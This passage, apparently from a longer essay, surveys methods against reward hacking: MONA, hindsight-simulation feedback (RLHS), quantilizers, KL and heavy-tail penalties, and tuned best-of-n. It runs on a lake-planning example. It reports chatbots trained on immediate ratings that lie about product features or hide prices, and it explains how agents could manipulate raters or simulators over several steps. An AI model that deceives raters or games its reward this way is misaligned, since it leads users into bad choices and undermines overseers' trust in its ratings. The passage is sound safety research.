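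MONA can still do better than imitating an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward the expert could expect to earn from the next step on, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state. The agent chooses the best single action assuming the expert will take over afterwards, which can't be worse than what the expert would have done. But the proof requires the approval to match the expert's expected reward exactly. If the designers get this match by letting the expert finish the task each time, they are using one of the less safe methods on the list.

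*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests where the losses might be, although it did not test MONA. The study put two versions of a small language model, one from before ordinary training over many steps and one from after, in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game, although it completed more tasks overall.

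The trained version's advantage was in recovering from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before a choice, the trained version chose better than the untrained one in about two-thirds of cases. After the wrong action, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and 51.3% of the grid games, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the untrained version. It also did relatively better late in a task than early on.

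If these results hold for larger models, much of the benefit of ordinary training comes from handling long sequences of steps, and a MONA agent would have to learn this from the overseer's approval. That may be possible for simple mistakes, since an overseer who sees the history can approve of correcting them. In the grid game, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of each move, and rewarding those values made the agent's results steadier, especially when it had few moves. In a tool-use task where no one could calculate exact values, cruder signals for individual steps did not help when the agent had few turns. A MONA overseer would usually be unable to calculate them either.

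Designers can lessen this drawback by letting training look a few steps ahead and adding the overseer's approval at the end of those steps. Rewards after them then have no influence, which an ordinary discount factor cannot guarantee. But once training covers more than one step, expected later actions affect earlier ones in complicated ways, and the theorem about incentives no longer applies directly.

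In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could mostly detect and correct reward hacking in them. They expected MONA to become useful once developers could no longer detect important hacks, and sooner where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. Chatbot training with human feedback is already similar to MONA when people rate single replies, so adopting MONA would mainly disadvantage agents that learn from the results of long tasks.

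One critic argued that developers should sacrifice performance for other precautions instead, such as using weaker models where possible, unless MONA turns out to reduce performance very little or someone shows that invisible multi-step hacking is a serious danger. Shah replied that developers may not recognise that such hacking caused the damage they see. For example, a programming agent could learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. When the programs later fail, the developers may blame bad luck and fix each failure separately. They would notice the cause only if they also trained an agent with MONA and found that its programs failed less often.

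Shah also thinks a first attempt at MONA would probably go badly, because designers need practice at giving useful approval. If developers wait until hidden hacking is a problem, they will have to learn this under pressure. When a reader of the blog post asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being hackable, Shah agreed the tests would be valuable but said the core team had moved on to other work.

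## Showing the rater a simulated outcome first

MONA's overseers judge an action by whether it seems like a good idea, without looking at how it turned out. In the same month of 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"). In their method, a user gets advice from an AI system, acts on it and sees a simulated result before anyone rates the advice.

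People usually rate a chatbot's advice as soon as the conversation ends. This is foresight feedback because it depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the chatbot has just influenced those expectations. Hindsight feedback comes after the rater has seen a real or simulated outcome. The residents who watch a video of each plan for the lake give a kind of hindsight feedback, so the evidence on RLHS also applies to them.

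### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, which includes both what they believe and what they are inclined to do. Let s be a possible state of the world, and let V(s, z) be the utility the user will get on average if the world is in state s and they act on z. Liang and colleagues define two values, which in simplified notation are

foresight value = sum over all s of b(s | z) × V(s, z)

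hindsight value = sum over all s of p(s) × V(s, z).

Here b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and p(s) is the probability the AI system's world model assigns to s.

Good advice can raise both values by leading the user to a better decision, which raises V. Advice can also raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic, which changes b. Advice can't change p as long as the world model hasn't read it.

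One of their examples is a customer who wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The chatbot can see product data that the customer can't:

| Option | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

On their utility scale, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying a television without the required feature is worth −1. A television with the feature is worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If B lacks 8K, C is worth 1 and A is worth 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

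A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B and claimed it has 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended C.

Suppose that one in five televisions with no stated resolution has 8K, and that the customer believes whatever the chatbot says. If B has 8K, C is worth only 1,010/1,438, or 0.70, because B would have been cheaper. The expected value of buying C is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.94.

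| What the chatbot tells the customer | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has 8K, and B's resolution is unknown | C | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| B has 8K | B | 1.00 | −0.60 |

With foresight feedback, the false claim gains 0.06, so training favours it. With hindsight feedback, it loses 1.54.

The false claim scores well again if the simulation depends on the advice. Suppose the designers give the world model the whole conversation and it treats what the chatbot wrote about B as true. The simulated customer then unpacks an 8K television, and the hindsight value of the lie rises from −0.60 to 1. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The prompt still has to include what the customer bought, but not what the chatbot promised.

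They add that the chatbot has no incentive to distort an inaccurate world model, because its advice can't affect the model's errors. That is true, but the chatbot can still steer customers towards choices the model gets wrong. If the world model wrongly predicts with certainty that every television with no stated resolution has 8K, recommending B earns the highest rating, even though the simulation doesn't take the conversation as input.

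### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features, some of which the product data didn't specify. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training on each kind of advice.

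They used two main training methods. PPO first trains a reward model on the comparisons and then adjusts the chatbot to score highly on it. DPO adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons. In the condition with simulated outcomes shown here, customers learned only about the product they had bought. The results for Llama-2-7B on shopping were:

| Training method | When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
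|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was negative, which is worse than buying nothing. PPO reduced utility more than DPO, perhaps because it optimizes more strongly for highly rated answers. Showing raters simulated outcomes first made average utility positive with both methods, although 0.18 is still low when the best purchase is worth 1. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because sometimes no option meets the requirement and the best possible result is 0.

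The simulator didn't have to be very good. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12. The benefits also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes, and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

### The study with 200 people

The customers and judges in those experiments were all simulated. Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, with 200 people recruited online. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the version trained with simulated outcomes.

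Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the prices. They then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their purchase met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is how often people regretted their decision.

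| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to replace the chatbot that was costing its customers money. Immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility, but immediate ratings of the other one did.

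This is good evidence that training on simulated raters can help real people, at least with a simple purchase. It doesn't show how well the method works when real people supply the training feedback. The purchases were also imaginary, and participants received the same $1.10 whatever they chose.

The study also tested hindsight under the conditions where it helps most, because buyers were told whether the product met their requirement. A real buyer might watch a television for years without noticing that the picture isn't 8K.

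In a separate check on the simulated raters, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement on preferences, because a model that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

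### Simulated outcomes against MONA

In their MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS, unlike MONA, addresses a single-step hack in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. But they object that feedback based on outcomes can reward manipulation spread over several steps, as it did in their loan experiment. For future systems more capable than people, they think it will be safer to use foresight feedback and find other ways to deal with single-step hacks.

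An invented extension of the shopping example shows both problems. Suppose the chatbot helps the customer write a checklist for inspecting the television when it arrives, and then recommends B. If the checklist leaves out resolution, the customer will tick every box, see how little B cost and give the chatbot a high rating.

| How designers train the two steps | Checklist | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
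| One rating after the simulated inspection, credited to both steps | Leaves out resolution | B, with a false claim |
| MONA, with each step rated before any outcome | Includes resolution | B, with a false claim |
| MONA for the checklist, and a simulated inspection for the recommendation only | Includes resolution | C |

In the first case, the simulated inspection rewards the chatbot for making the inspection useless. Under MONA, the customer rates the checklist on its own and prefers one that covers the feature they asked for. But they also rate the recommendation before the television arrives, so the false claim still wins their approval.

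The combination in the last row gets both steps right because the checklist step gets no credit for the later sale, and the sale has to pass a proper inspection. Neither team tested this combination, and it requires designers to divide the task so that no single step can both weaken the inspection and benefit from the weaker inspection.

Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate, because raters will see more realistic outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues, however, expect a perfect simulator to bring back much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning.

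Both can be right, because a better simulator reduces the forecast error, A − R, but not the rating error, R − U. When a chatbot makes one recommendation about a product with clear specifications, most of the error probably comes from the customer's mistaken expectations, so simulation should help a lot. If an agent can spend months arranging what its overseers will see, a realistic simulation would show them the same misleading record they would see in reality.

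### Harms that the simulation leaves out

Even in the shopping task, customers who saw an outcome could miss something important. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes told the customer that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81.

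A simulation of that purchase would show a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the customer would have no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that showing customers only the product they bought may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. When they instead revealed everything about all the options, satisfaction aligned with true utility. For the lake, this would mean simulating the plans the town rejected as well as the one it chose.

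The simulation can also stop too early. Liang and colleagues prove that the raters' preferences come closer to those of someone who saw the entire future as the simulation covers more steps. If it covers the starting step and N further steps, the part it leaves out can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which each further step reduces the weight of a reward. Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.9 and yearly rewards lie between 0 and 1. All the years together can then be worth at most 10, and with N at 5 the missing years could still change the comparison by up to 5.3. With N at 40, the limit is 0.13. The town may therefore need a much longer video, but forecast errors build up over long simulations. The theorem also assumes that raters correctly value whatever they see.

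*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a related method aimed at harms that are less obvious and slower to appear. The method simulates how a language model's advice would affect society and uses the projected consequences to improve the advice. It produced large improvements on tests that included a new set of prompts about indirect harm. But harms the simulation doesn't model still don't affect the feedback.

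### Harms that the rater does not recognise

A simulation may show the harm in a form the rater doesn't understand. Suppose the residents' video now includes a chart of a toxin building up in the fish, but the residents have never heard of the toxin. They might ignore the chart because the water is clear. If the system can predict that they will, the theorem by Friedl and colleagues about learnable mistakes still applies, even though the video showed the harm.

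The chatbot can also influence how raters interpret the outcome, because raters in RLHS see the simulated result but also remember the conversation. Suppose the chatbot falsely warns the customer that 8K may need a software update. When the picture turns out to be 4K, the customer may blame the manufacturer and still rate the chatbot highly. Keeping the conversation out of the world model doesn't prevent this, since the false warning affects the rating and not the simulated outcome.

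### Simulators that do not show failure

Advice can also score well because the simulator rarely shows anything going wrong. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme example. Researchers trained walking policies in simulators built from 10,000 recorded data points of a robot walking without falling. The simulators built from a single network predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. Under actual physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

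A simulator with five prediction heads had the opposite problem. It predicted a fall by about step 17 in every episode, and one of the two policies trained in it stood still. The equivalent for an adviser would be to recommend buying nothing because every simulated purchase goes badly.

Simulated people can be too agreeable in a similar way. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the first part of each conversation and compared its next reply with what the customer had written.

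The model imitated eventual buyers well. But among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real replies seemed to show the customer considering the purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could be impatient or uninterested made the simulated customers less eager on average, but it also made the simulated buyers too reluctant.

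After a sales pitch, 75% of the simulated customers considered buying, compared with 45% of the real ones. An adviser trained on the simulated customers would learn that pressure works better than it does. The check in RLHS couldn't have detected this problem, because its participants had all been told what they wanted to buy.

Simulated people also give generous ratings. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks carried out with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the agent succeeded more often with them. GPT-5.1, one of the simulated users, overrated the agent by 18% of the rating scale. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, so newer models won't necessarily fix this.

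But the errors don't all favour the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users overestimated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. They were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If a town trained its adviser on simulated residents, the advice might suit some residents better than others.

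Imperfect simulators can still be useful for training. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, agents trained in a simulated environment did better on one set of office tasks than agents trained in the real environment, possibly because the simulation gave more consistent feedback. RLHS also worked well in a narrow shopping task, where the chatbot had little opportunity to try things the simulator couldn't handle. A planner that invents new ways to clean a lake would have much more opportunity to do so.

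### Waiting for the real outcome

Designers can avoid simulator errors by waiting for the real outcome. Two recent projects do this for forecasts of real events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. For each question, the model received only news published before a cut-off date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. A second model with access to later news determined the answer.

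For a predicted probability p, the reward was ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't, so giving honest probabilities earns the highest average reward. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, answering 70% earns −0.61 on average, while answering 90% earns −0.76.

Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average squared error fell from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model about seven times larger, without this training, scored 0.211. The model that determined the answers had no access to the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't gain by influencing it. RLHS needs its world model to be independent in the same way.

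These questions resolved within days or weeks, and the researchers could use past events instead of waiting. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on live events. Each evening, the system had AI agents forecast events due to be settled the next day, stored the forecasts, and collected the answers about 24 hours later. Over eight days of training, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning their probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

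Even with a delay of one day, 35.65% of the questions had no available answer when the system checked. Han and colleagues discarded those questions and left longer delays to future work. Discarding late answers would be risky at the lake, because the water clears within weeks but the harm from toxins may take years to show. A system that dropped unresolved outcomes would learn mainly that settling agents work. The town needs five years to judge one plan, and FutureWorld could complete more than 1,800 daily rounds in that time.

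Training on real outcomes is also safer for forecasting the news than for planning. A forecaster usually can't affect whether the event happens, so it can earn more reward only by predicting better. A planner changes the outcome and can also change what people see of it, so rewarding it for real results would bring back the multi-step hacks that MONA was designed to prevent.

Real outcomes therefore seem better suited to training the world model than to rewarding the planner. The town could use records of earlier clean-ups elsewhere to train a model to predict what happened after each one began. This would avoid the wait and the risk to another lake. But the records would cover only treatments someone had tried and results someone had measured. A plan that permanently poisons a lake would be in the training data only if another town had already made that mistake and discovered the cause.

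## Limiting how hard plans are searched

The town can also leave the forecasts and ratings as they are and search less hard for the highest-rated plan. It will then find fewer plans that are rated highly because of errors, but also fewer very good ones.

### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The 2014 argument about siren worlds came with several remedies of this kind. One is satisficing, discussed earlier, which means picking at random among all the options that are good enough. Siren and marketing worlds get the highest ratings but are rare, so ordinary acceptable worlds should far outnumber them.

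Going through the options in random order and accepting the first one that qualifies gives every acceptable option the same chance as before, without the need to find them all. In the earlier population, where one plan in 1,000 was deceptive (rated 6 but worth −10), residents who required a rating above 2 would look at about 13 plans on average. The risk of accepting a deceptive one would still be about one in 80. But the order has to be unrelated to the ratings. If the planner keeps adjusting a proposal until it passes, the first acceptable plan may pass because of an error.

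People can also limit how many futures they consider. A thousand futures picked at random would almost certainly include no siren world, but probably no good one either. Suppose one future in a million is good and one in a trillion is deceptive. A random sample of a billion futures would then include about a thousand good ones, with only a 0.1% chance of including a deceptive one. But nobody knows the real frequencies, or even whether good futures are more common than deceptive ones.

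Restricting the search to realistic options could help, because a larger share of them should be good. Suppose people list 25 important yes-or-no decisions, such as which of 25 AI systems to switch on together or which charities to support. These decisions have 2²⁵ (about 33 million) possible combinations, far fewer than the number of possible futures. For the lake, the decisions might include whether to dredge the north basin, plant reeds or close the factory outflow.

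This holds only if none of the options is itself optimised for approval. A contractor's AI system might, for example, have designed a plan to please the residents. If one decision is whether to adopt that plan, half of the 33 million combinations include it, and it is the result of another, possibly much larger search.

Even with that proviso, 33 million plans is so many that if one in 1,000 were deceptive, the highest-rated plan would very probably be deceptive. The restriction works only if combinations of familiar measures are much less likely to be deceptive than arbitrary plans. This is plausible for dredging and reed beds, but less so for 25 AI systems that could interact in unexpected ways.

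### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned satisficing into an exact rule with a guarantee. The rule starts from a base distribution, γ, which gives each plan a probability before anyone looks at the ratings. For example, γ could reflect how likely experienced engineers are to propose each plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of γ, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. When q is 1, it imitates the engineers, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a search for the highest rating.

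Taylor shows that relying on a quantilizer costs at most 1/q times as much, on average, as relying on γ. To see why, let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never negative and which the ratings may miss entirely. The top fraction has a total probability of q under γ. Picking from it multiplies the probability of each plan in it by 1/q and reduces the probability of every other plan to 0. (A plan on the boundary falls somewhere in between.) So no plan's new probability Q(a) exceeds γ(a)/q, and

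sum over all a of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum over all a of γ(a) × c(a).

The proof never uses the ratings, so the bound holds however wrong they are.

Taylor also shows that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected rating. All the harm might come from a single plan, and nobody knows which one, so the guarantee requires that no plan become more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer gets the highest expected rating within that limit because it raises the probabilities of the top-rated plans as far as allowed and drops the rest.

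Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because taking the best of n plans makes each plan at most n times as likely as under γ. Best-of-10 is therefore as safe by this measure as a 0.1-quantilizer. When n is 33 million, the bound is far too loose to be useful.

Suppose the base distribution is the population with one deceptive plan in 1,000. The deceptive plans are all in the top 10%, so they make up 0.001/0.1, or 1%, of it. The ordinary plans in the top 10% are worth 1.24 on average, so the expected true value is

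0.99 × 1.24 + 0.01 × (−10) ≈ 1.13.

This hardly depends on how many plans the planner generates. With ten plans, the top 10% is a single plan, worth about 1.0 on average. With thousands, the average is 1.13, and the chance of a deceptive plan is still 1%. Taking the highest-rated of 1,000 plans would lead to a deceptive one 63% of the time. The choice of q matters much more:

| Fraction the town picks from (q) | Chance of a deceptive plan | Expected true value |
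|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.13 |
| 4% | 2.5% | 1.24 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 99% | −9.9 |

The best q is about 4%, but to calculate that, the town would need to know how common and how harmful deceptive plans are. A rough guess at q would be good enough here, since any value from 3% to 10% gives nearly the same result.

One objection to ordinary satisficing is that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser to do its work, because the maximiser's plan would almost certainly be good enough. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing over its decisions in this way if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution γ.

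### Unsafe base distributions and repeated choices

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If 5% of the base plans were deceptive instead of 0.1%, they would make up half of the top 10%, and the expected true value would fall to about −4.3.

Records of past projects can help estimate the risk. If engineers have carried out 1,000 clean-ups without a disaster, the true rate of disasters is probably below 0.3%, and a 0.1-quantilizer would keep it below 3%. The town needs only the results of ordinary plans for this estimate, not those of the highest-rated ones. But the records must cover the same kind of plans that the quantilizer samples from, and someone must have checked for the harm. A model that imitates engineers may also occasionally produce a plan that no engineer would, and the quantilizer could make such plans ten times as common. A planner trained to get high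 approval ratings is an even worse base, because its training has already favored plans that please the residents.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If one is used separately for 100 unconnected lakes, the guarantee still holds for each lake, but with a 1% risk each time, the chance of at least one deceptive plan is 63%. The problem is worse when the choices affect one another. Suppose a settling agent is harmless unless the town uses it for ten weeks in a row. Engineers choose it in one week out of ten, independently each time, so the chance that they use it throughout a ten-week programme is one in ten billion. If it gets the highest rating every week, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses weekly will use it every time. This makes each weekly choice ten times as likely as before, and therefore makes ten in a row ten billion times as likely.

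The town can avoid this by applying the quantilizer once, to complete ten-week programmes. The chance of ten doses in a row is then at most one in a billion. But residents then have to rate whole programmes, which is harder than rating a week's work and brings back the large plans that approval of small actions was supposed to avoid.

### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually limit the search with a penalty. They start from a trusted policy π₀ and train a new policy π to maximise

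average approval rating − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the trusted policy. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each plan's probability under the trusted policy by a factor proportional to exp(A/β).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when the ratings have a heavy tail, which means that extreme ratings become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The KL divergence charges little for a change that affects few choices, and with a heavy tail a few choices can be enough. Suppose the trusted policy's plans have ratings above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy can raise the average rating by about 10 if it usually behaves like the trusted one but occasionally picks a plan rated above t:

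| Rating the picked plans exceed (t) | How often the policy picks one | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.067% | 0.013 |

For comparison, taking the best of ten plans has a KL divergence of about 1.4. With a large enough t, the policy can gain the extra 10 points with almost no penalty. If errors cause the extreme ratings and true values have a light tail, the policy will be hardly better than the trusted one despite its much higher ratings.

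The penalty works much better when errors have light tails and are independent of true value. In the earlier example with normal errors, a β of 1 raises the average rating by 2 and the average true value by 1, and halving β doubles both. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit, as long as true value has no upper limit.

Light-tailed rating errors are not enough to make strict selection reliable unless the errors are also independent of the plans' true value. In one counterexample, the rating is exactly right for plans whose true value is below −1 or above 1, but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre plans in between. A very high rating then almost always belongs to a mediocre plan with a large error. Satisficing with a very high threshold also fails when errors have a sufficiently heavy tail,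 just as strict selection did in the earlier case with power-law errors.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models have heavy tails. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normal. They also searched for text that Starling would score highly. Even if a policy used the best text they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This suggests that the catastrophic case wasn't a danger for these models, though a stronger search might find higher scores. Earlier experiments with light-tailed reward models still showed true quality falling, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality were not independent.

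A score out of ten has no heavy tail, so the catastrophic case cannot occur with the residents' ratings. But the lake population shows that a KL penalty can still do badly if the largest errors belong to terrible plans. The table compares four rules, each at roughly its best setting for that population:

| Rule | Setting | Chance of a deceptive plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top q | q = 4% | 2.5% | 1.2 |
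| Best-of-n | n = 30 | 3.0% | 1.1 |
| Probability proportional to A − t, and 0 if A is below t | t = 1.2 | 3.0% | 0.9 |
| KL penalty | β = 1.8 | 2.0% | 0.3 |

Because exp(A/β) grows so quickly with the rating, the KL penalty has to be strong to keep deceptive plans rare. A penalty that strong also leaves a substantial chance of selecting a mediocre plan.

### Stronger penalties, and best-of-n with lighter tails

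The third rule in the table comes from replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in any plan's probability more heavily. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a family of penalties called the Rényi divergences. The order of the divergence, α, determines how heavily it penalizes large increases in probability. An α of 1 gives the KL divergence, and an α of 2 leads to the same rule as chi-squared.

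In one experiment, a small language model was trained on a reward model's scores, which were raised to powers of up to 10 to give them heavier tails. A stronger reward model, not used in training, then scored the results. With the KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the trusted one, but with α between 2 and 10 they typically rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when the policy learned to attack a reward model with strings of nonsense. These results are encouraging, but the reward model used for judging could share mistakes with the one used in training.

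Zhang and colleagues also prove that the winner's average rating in best-of-n rises at most roughly in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ), provided the chance of a rating more extreme than t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ). Here K is a scale and θ describes the tail. Normal ratings have θ = 2, while values below 1 give heavy tails, though lighter than any power law. Going from 10 plans to 1,000 triples ln n, so the limit grows by a factor of about 1.7 for normal ratings and about 9 if θ is 0.5.

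Best-of-n therefore can't reach the unlimited ratings that a KL penalty allows with almost no KL divergence. But the theorem limits only the rating, not the loss in true value. In the lake population, the highest-rated of 1,000 plans has an expected rating of only 5.5 and an expected true value of −5.5.

### Working out from data how hard to search

All of these rules require choosing n, q or β. Recent methods set the value from data, and they differ mainly in what data they need.

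HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the point at which searching harder stops raising the average true score. It needs a sample of candidates with both ratings and true scores. It can tune n itself or soft best-of-n, which generates n candidates and picks one at random, with higher probabilities for higher ratings. It can also tune best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of candidates and closely imitates the best policy under a KL penalty without retraining. HedgeTune assumes that the true score has at most one turning point as search increases, so it could choose badly if there are several.

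Gui and colleagues use true scores more sparingly. They split the data for a task in half and use one half to check whether the top-rated eighth of candidates is worse than average. If it is, they use that half to choose a cap on n and test the cap on the other half. Otherwise, they leave n unchanged. Their check identified the cases where a cap would help, but so did a simpler measure of how often the reward model puts pairs of answers in the right order.

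Both methods are hard to apply to the lake, where each true score takes five years to obtain. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by using only the ratings. The method scales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then estimates, separately for each question, how many candidates are close to 1. It behaves much like best-of-n when such candidates are rare, and spreads its choice more evenly over the candidates when they are common, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail. They argue that too much caution wastes the search when high ratings are rare, and too little invites reward hacking when they are common.

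But the ratings alone can't show whether the top plans are good, because a brilliant plan and a deceptive one can both be rated 6. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap would help using only the spread of the highest scores, they did worse than chance (0.36, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1). The check that used true scores got 0.98. They did not test *Best-of-Tails* itself, which uses a different measure of the tail.

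A third approach is to be cautious from the start. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply a chi-squared penalty during selection, a method they call inference-time pessimism. Designers must set the penalty's strength, but beyond a certain point, generating more candidates no longer makes the result worse. In the lake population, the corresponding rule with t at 1.2 would keep the expected true value at about 0.9 whether the planner generated a thousand plans or a million.

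Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any selection rule, there are cases in which the chosen plan falls short of the ideal one by at least ¼ × √C × ε. Here ε is the typical size (root mean square) of the rating errors on ordinary candidates, and C measures how rarely the planner generates the ideal plan, so C is 100 if the ideal plan is one in 100. If C is 100 and ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.25. This lower bound rises as the ideal plan becomes rarer.

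| Method | What the designers need | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune | True scores for a sample of candidates | About 10% higher true score than best-of-n, from about 50 candidates up, when ratings misled only in the top 5% |
| Cap by Gui and colleagues | True scores, including for top-rated candidates | 0.85 percentage points more correct answers than best-of-32 over 65 combinations of task and reward model, and 9.2 points more in the six with bad top ratings |
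| *Best-of-Tails* | Ratings only | Better than fixed rules across mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests |
| Inference-time pessimism | A penalty strength | Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall with more candidates, while that of best-of-n did |

The 10% gain comes from an artificial test in which Khalaf and colleagues reversed the link between rating and true score for the top candidates. Gui and colleagues found almost no gain in most cases and a large gain in a few, which is probably closer to what designers can expect from existing reward models. A soft version of best-of-n, applied to every case, did about as well as their cap.

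### What a weaker search gives up

If the lake population contained no deceptive plans, the best of 1,000 plans would be worth 2.29, while a random plan from the top 10% would be worth 1.24. The town would give up nearly half the possible improvement for protection it didn't need.

The loss is greater for rare breakthroughs. Suppose one plan in 10,000 uses a bacterium that safely digests the toxins, and the residents rightly give it the highest rating. A town that took the top-rated of 10,000 randomly drawn plans would have a 63% chance of getting it. A 0.1-quantilizer would have only a 0.1% chance, because the rule that limits harm also stops it from making a good plan more than ten times as likely as in a random draw.

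Picking from the top 10% of familiar treatments is probably good enough for a town whose engineers already have decent plans for its lake. The town gets a clearly better plan than average, and misses a breakthrough it might not have found anyway. But if every familiar treatment would fail, this method won't save the lake.

In that case, better proposals help more than a harder search. If the town found engineers whose plans were better by 1 on average, with the same spread of true values and errors, the top 10% of their plans would have an average true value of 2.24, nearly as high as the best of 1,000 from the original population. The risk would be no higher, as long as the new engineers didn't produce more deceptive plans.

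## Making ratings harder to fool

If the residents could rate plans more accurately, the town could search harder without choosing so many deceptive ones. But the world model may contain information about the deep water that the residents lack, since it could have been trained on data from lakes where someone tested the mud.

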